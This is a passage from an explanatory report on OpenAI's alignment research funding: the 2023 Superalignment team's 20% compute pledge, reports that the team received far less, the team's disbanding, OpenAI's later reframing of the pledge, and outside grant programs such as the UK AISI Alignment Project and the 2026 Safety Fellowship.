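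Outsiders also lacked access to the most capable models. Burns said that weak-to-strong research does not need them, and the grantees' papers confirm that useful work is possible without them. But researchers without access will tend to choose questions that do not require it. They can use random feature networks to show why a student might outperform its teacher, but not to find out whether a frontier model will do so when trained on human preferences, the setting where the method worked worst in 2023.

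By 2026 OpenAI had partly accepted both objections. In February it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set up. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company acknowledged that research requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for outsiders, and said that it did much of this work itself. It wanted independent researchers to pursue ideas that might not fit any one organization's plans, including "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", in case today's dominant methods stop working. In 2023 Aschenbrenner had complained that too many alignment researchers were doing blue-sky theory with little connection to real models.

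OpenAI also had no influence over which projects were chosen, though its money let the fund support more of them. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the process. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then had expert reviewers and a board assess the full proposals. It funded 60, or roughly 7% of the applicants, and published all their names. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. Some of the projects differ greatly from ordinary machine learning research. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

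This arrangement is slower than the Fast Grants. The fund opened in July 2025 and took about seven months to name its first grantees. But it selects grantees independently and publishes a list that anyone can use to follow up the results. Schmidt also supports the fund, and Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, was among its first backers. By the time it backed the fund, Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety program. That is about the size of the whole 2023 program, with roughly half as many recipients.

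OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship on 6 April, returning to choosing people itself. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support and a mentor from OpenAI, and they can work remotely or alongside each other in Berkeley. By the end they should have produced substantial work such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Mentors are a clear improvement on a Slack workspace for people new to the field. Selection was slower, with answers due up to twelve weeks after applications closed. The priorities are also closer to current products than before, and include privacy, misuse and the oversight of AI agents. The announcement does not mention superintelligence or weak-to-strong generalization.

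According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation that covered its disbanded safety teams. The company probably needed longer than that to plan a program with fixed dates and a partner in Berkeley, but it could choose when to announce it. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's public API but no access to its internal systems, so they are not much better placed than the 2024 grantees to do work that requires access to a frontier model's internals.

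## What did the 20% compute pledge promise, and what did the team receive?

OpenAI made a larger promise to its own researchers than to outsiders. In July 2023, five months before the grants opened, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. People familiar with the Superalignment team's work later said the team received far less. The pledge was vaguely worded, so it is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short.

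The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" as of July 2023, so compute it acquired later does not count. The phrase leaves unclear whether the total included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. In one part of its announcement, OpenAI promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, without naming a team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, from developing methods to deploying them. But the first lines of the announcement introduce the team and the 20% in one sentence and assign the compute to "this effort". Leike gave both versions when he spoke to Filan that month, saying the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

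Other people soon dropped the qualifications. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Leike also used the short form, in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

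### How much compute 20% could mean

The team did not know how to calculate the 20% figure, according to a source in Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 identical chips in July 2023, ran all of them throughout the first year, and then doubled its number of chips every year. The pledge applies only to the original 100,000. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

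| Chips in use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Whole company | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

Alignment gets four times as much compute under the most generous reading of the pledge as under the other readings. In the first year it gets ten times as many chips, 20,000 instead of 2,000.

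The bottom row shows that, even on the generous reading, alignment's share of the whole company's compute falls from 20% in the first year to 10%, 5% and finally 2.5%. Once total compute has grown by a factor of $g$, the promised share is $20\%/g$. At 5% a year, the share in the fourth year would be about 0.6%. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise in full while giving alignment a smaller share of its compute every year.

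OpenAI's planned spending has grown much faster than doubling every year. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. If OpenAI had spent all of that on compute by July of that year, a fifth would have been $2 billion, or about 0.14% of the later commitments.

OpenAI could have left most of the compute for the fourth year in good faith, because the team planned to run its automated researcher on a huge scale that year and would have needed the most compute then. But the team still needed enough compute in the early years to develop the methods, and it could not plan for a fourth-year increase that nobody had confirmed.

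### What the team received

Kahn published his investigation on 21 May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the team. He based it on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. Instead, they said, the team got far less than 20%, through an allocation in the company's regular compute budget that management reassessed every quarter.

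OpenAI researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings. The sources said senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

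All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Because the pledge used that same baseline, the company's later growth doesn't explain the shortfall. OpenAI may still have meant to catch up later, but a budget that managers could change every quarter, with no schedule for the remaining years, is hard to distinguish from no commitment.

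Some of the anonymous sources feared for their jobs and others for their equity, though they may also have had grievances. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it. Leike, one of the team's two leaders, backed the main complaint under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

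The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then, after a staff revolt, took him back. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be partly true, since a team already short of compute can lose more, but they suggest different causes. A shortage from the start would mean that OpenAI gave the team too little compute even while Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was leading it. If the shortage mainly began in November, the likely cause is that Sutskever lost his influence.

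Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and had told him of the decision. He soon said publicly that he regretted his part in it, and he left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but the sources denied this and said he had no access to its work. They also said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute.

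Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was therefore already absent when the grants opened on 14 December, about three weeks after Altman's return. OpenAI still credited him as a contributor to the grants announcement. He may have helped plan the program before November, but Leike would have had to run it without him.

The first specific figure appeared in April 2026, when Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation as reporting that the team got only around 1% to 2%, "on the oldest hardware". The figure is second-hand, and the summary omits what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of OpenAI's total compute in, say, spring 2024, it isn't directly comparable to the 20%, which refers to the company's stock in July 2023. In the invented example, a team with 2,000 chips in the second year has 1% of the company's total but 2% of the original stock.

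The two measures could lead to very different conclusions. For 2% of total compute to equal 20% of the July 2023 stock, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold during the team's ten months, or twentyfold for 1%. Kahn's sources contradict this. But to match the 5%-a-year reading, total compute would only have had to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is easier to believe. The New Yorker's figure is therefore consistent with the sources' account of a neglected team, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the least demanding version of its promise.

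The detail about old hardware is also ambiguous. Older chips do less work, so counting chips would overstate the team's compute. But the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was bound to become some of its oldest, so the team could expect old machines if the company took its own wording literally.

The team still did some research despite the shortage. The weak-to-strong paper used models up to the size of GPT-4, so the team evidently had a fair amount of compute in 2023. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the more ambitious ideas. This was a serious problem because the team's whole plan, as Leike had put it, was to turn compute into alignment.

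### The end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reprinted in a profile, he made no complaint and wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as a person, that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

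Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, world-class security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That policy is reasonable for products, but OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team because it expected tests that depend on human judgment to fail for superhuman models.

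Leike listed the compute shortage among his reasons for leaving, but Sutskever, the team's other leader, gave a different reason in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he said, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He went on to found another company, Safe Superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told Bloomberg in 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman did not, though Hinton did not work at OpenAI.

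Musk's case came to trial in 2026, and some of the testimony concerned the team. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever told the court the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work those teams did.

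OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that AI development needed massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer fits poorly with the 2023 plan, which needed enormous amounts of compute for alignment itself. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony, reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would close. For Superalignment, Kahn's date of May is more reliable because he was reporting the news that week.

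The jury sided with OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict is little help in determining how much compute the Superalignment team received.

### How OpenAI later described the pledge

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, two months after the team closed, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its 20% commitment and what it was doing to fulfill it. If OpenAI did not plan to honor it, they asked what percentage of its computing resources actually went to AI safety research. Like most people, the senators left out the July 2023 limit.

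Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company was still upholding the commitment. He still limited it to computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", but he described its purpose as AI safety and said it had always covered safety work across the company. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had delivered. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Altman repeated that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", without mentioning the limit to compute already secured.

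OpenAI's point about the team was reasonable, because the 2023 announcement did expect others to contribute. The change of purpose is much harder to defend, because the 20% was for aligning superintelligence. The announcement described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias, as "in addition to" the new team's work. If the 20% covers all safety work, OpenAI can count work that it was already paying for and would need in order to sell its products.

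Altman's version also changes the amount. Taken literally, it promises a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be 40,000 chips instead of 20,000 in the second year of the invented example. That would be more generous if "safety efforts" had a clear boundary, but the term could include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or testing a model before release. According to Tech Brew, Altman later told The New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which suggests a very loose boundary.

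The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to meet the literal terms. Doing so would probably take little of its current compute, since what it had in 2023 is a small part of what it uses today. Outsiders can't check whether it has met the terms unless OpenAI publishes how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and which work it counts toward the pledge.

### The pledge and the grants

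The pledge promised compute to the Superalignment team, while the Fast Grants gave money to outside researchers. Roughly comparing their values requires another hypothetical number. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was worth $1 billion, the pledge was worth $200 million, or 20 times the $10 million grants budget. If the team received 1% to 2% of that compute, its share was worth $10 million to $20 million, or one to two times the grants budget.

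OpenAI does not appear to have counted the grants toward the 20%. It announced the pledge before the grant program existed, and both Kwon and Altman referred only to computing resources. Counting the grants would also be hard to justify, because some of the money came from Eric Schmidt and recipients did not have to spend it on computing.

Cash was probably easier for OpenAI to give than compute, because chips that the Superalignment team used could not also train the next model or serve customers. But grants averaging at most $200,000 could not make up for the compute that the team's more ambitious projects lacked.

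If the April 2024 date of one award is typical, OpenAI disbanded the team only weeks after choosing the grantees, who had nearly all of their one or two years of funding left. The grants did not depend on the team's survival, and most of its members stayed at the company, so they could still have answered questions on Slack or held the planned office hours. But Leike had left, and the others had new jobs with other priorities.

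It is unclear how much of this contact took place. OpenAI had also hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. That decision would have come up around spring 2025, when the team that had wanted the fellowship no longer existed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI renewed the fellowship. The 2026 Safety Fellowship is a separate program.
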